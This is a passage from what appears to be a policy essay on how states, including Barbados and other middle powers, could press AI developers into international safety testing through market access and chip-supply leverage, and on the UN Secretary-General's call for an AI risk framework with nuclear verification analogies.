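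Several leaders want to use access to their markets to put pressure on AI companies. allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework* (2026) reports that President Macron told the Barbados summit that companies should have to accept the Paris Call's principles before they can enter a market. He said 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed the call. Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, wants the power to cut off a model in an emergency, and said it "has to be a condition of the sale". States could also make a right to see test results a condition.

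Acting alone, Barbados would struggle to make participation in the centre a condition of sale. Suppose, with invented figures, that participating costs a developer $20 million a year, and that it earns $3 million a year in profit from each of 30 countries. If one country imposes the condition, the developer does better by leaving that market. If all 30 impose it together, the developer would lose $90 million a year by leaving, so it should take part. The cost of participating barely rises with the number of countries, because they can all use the same tests.

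Such a group would be fragile. The developer could offer one member a discount or early access in return for dropping the condition, and others might follow. A government whose hospitals already depended on the model would also find it hard to carry out the threat.

Some middle powers can bargain with more than access to their customers. Scher and colleagues note that the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and that Taiwan's TSMC has about 90% of the market for making advanced chips. Dennis and colleagues observe that the United States has had to coordinate its export controls with Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. These governments could ask for equal access to test results in return for their cooperation. They could just as easily ask for their own seats on the council and leave Kenya and Barbados with nothing. In the 1970s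 Sweden pressed for a seismic exchange that other states could join, but it also needed their seismic stations.

### Why they might refuse

The United States showed in September that it wanted to test American models before Britain did, even though Britain is a close ally. It would find a centre with Chinese and Russian members much harder to accept. Each government would worry that its rivals' staff were there to learn which attacks work, and the companies would worry about their trade secrets.

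The US government also prefers to rely mainly on self-regulation. In September, President Trump brought together top executives, who signed an agreement on that basis, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026). CNA's *UN chief sounds alarm on AI risk after Trump plays it down* (2026) reports that he also played down the risk from AI that month. Companies that can satisfy their own government with promises have little reason to volunteer for foreign tests.

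Executives linked to Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX have called for AI development to slow down, while the heads of Nvidia and Meta want to press ahead. A developer willing to slow down if its competitors do the same could benefit from a centre that checked all of them, but one that wants to go as fast as possible would see the centre only as a source of delay.

Smaller states also have reasons for caution. Dennis and colleagues warn that powerful states could use shared benefits to coerce others, or withdraw them once others relied on them. A government that closed its own small testing team because the centre's bulletins were so good would struggle to evaluate AI systems if the United States or China later cut off the data.

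Frontier states are therefore most likely to accept incident warnings and a common format for results they already publish. They have much more to lose from letting an international body test unreleased models with the safeguards off, which is the access the island needed.

### The UN Secretary-General's call

At the Barbados summit on 23 November 2026, Guterres proposed that UN members begin discussing a framework for managing AI risks, develop it within a year and back it with credible, independent oversight. According to allAfrica, the framework would include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, basic transparency requirements, independent evaluation of advanced models, and support so that every country can put these into practice. The next day he asked the Security Council for common methods to evaluate and verify risks. The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk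 management framework within a year* (2026) reported that he saw safety measures, a testing regime and basic oversight requirements as a possible starting point.

Political interest has grown. Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026) reports that 135 leaders raised concerns about AI at the UN General Assembly in 2026, compared with three in 2017. allAfrica reports that 111 of the countries at a UN meeting on AI governance in July had never before taken part in any discussion of AI. But Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to carry the proposal through most of the year he allowed for it. The Secretary-General also can't order any state or company to take part.

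A year is very short for a treaty, but it could be enough for a modest start. Baker found that the strongest nuclear verification systems all grew out of weaker ones. International inspectors began with research reactors and later covered all of a country's nuclear facilities. An AI centre could begin with a repository of published results and a channel for incident reports, then add tests of open-weight models. It could request access to closed models once it had a record of protecting confidential information.

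Guterres's list, as reported, includes independent evaluation but leaves open who would receive the results. Governments without frontier AI developers could try to settle this first, while the centre still has little information worth withholding. The test-ban treaty gives every member access to all the data that reaches Vienna. An AI framework could include the same right, with exceptions only for material that would help an attacker.
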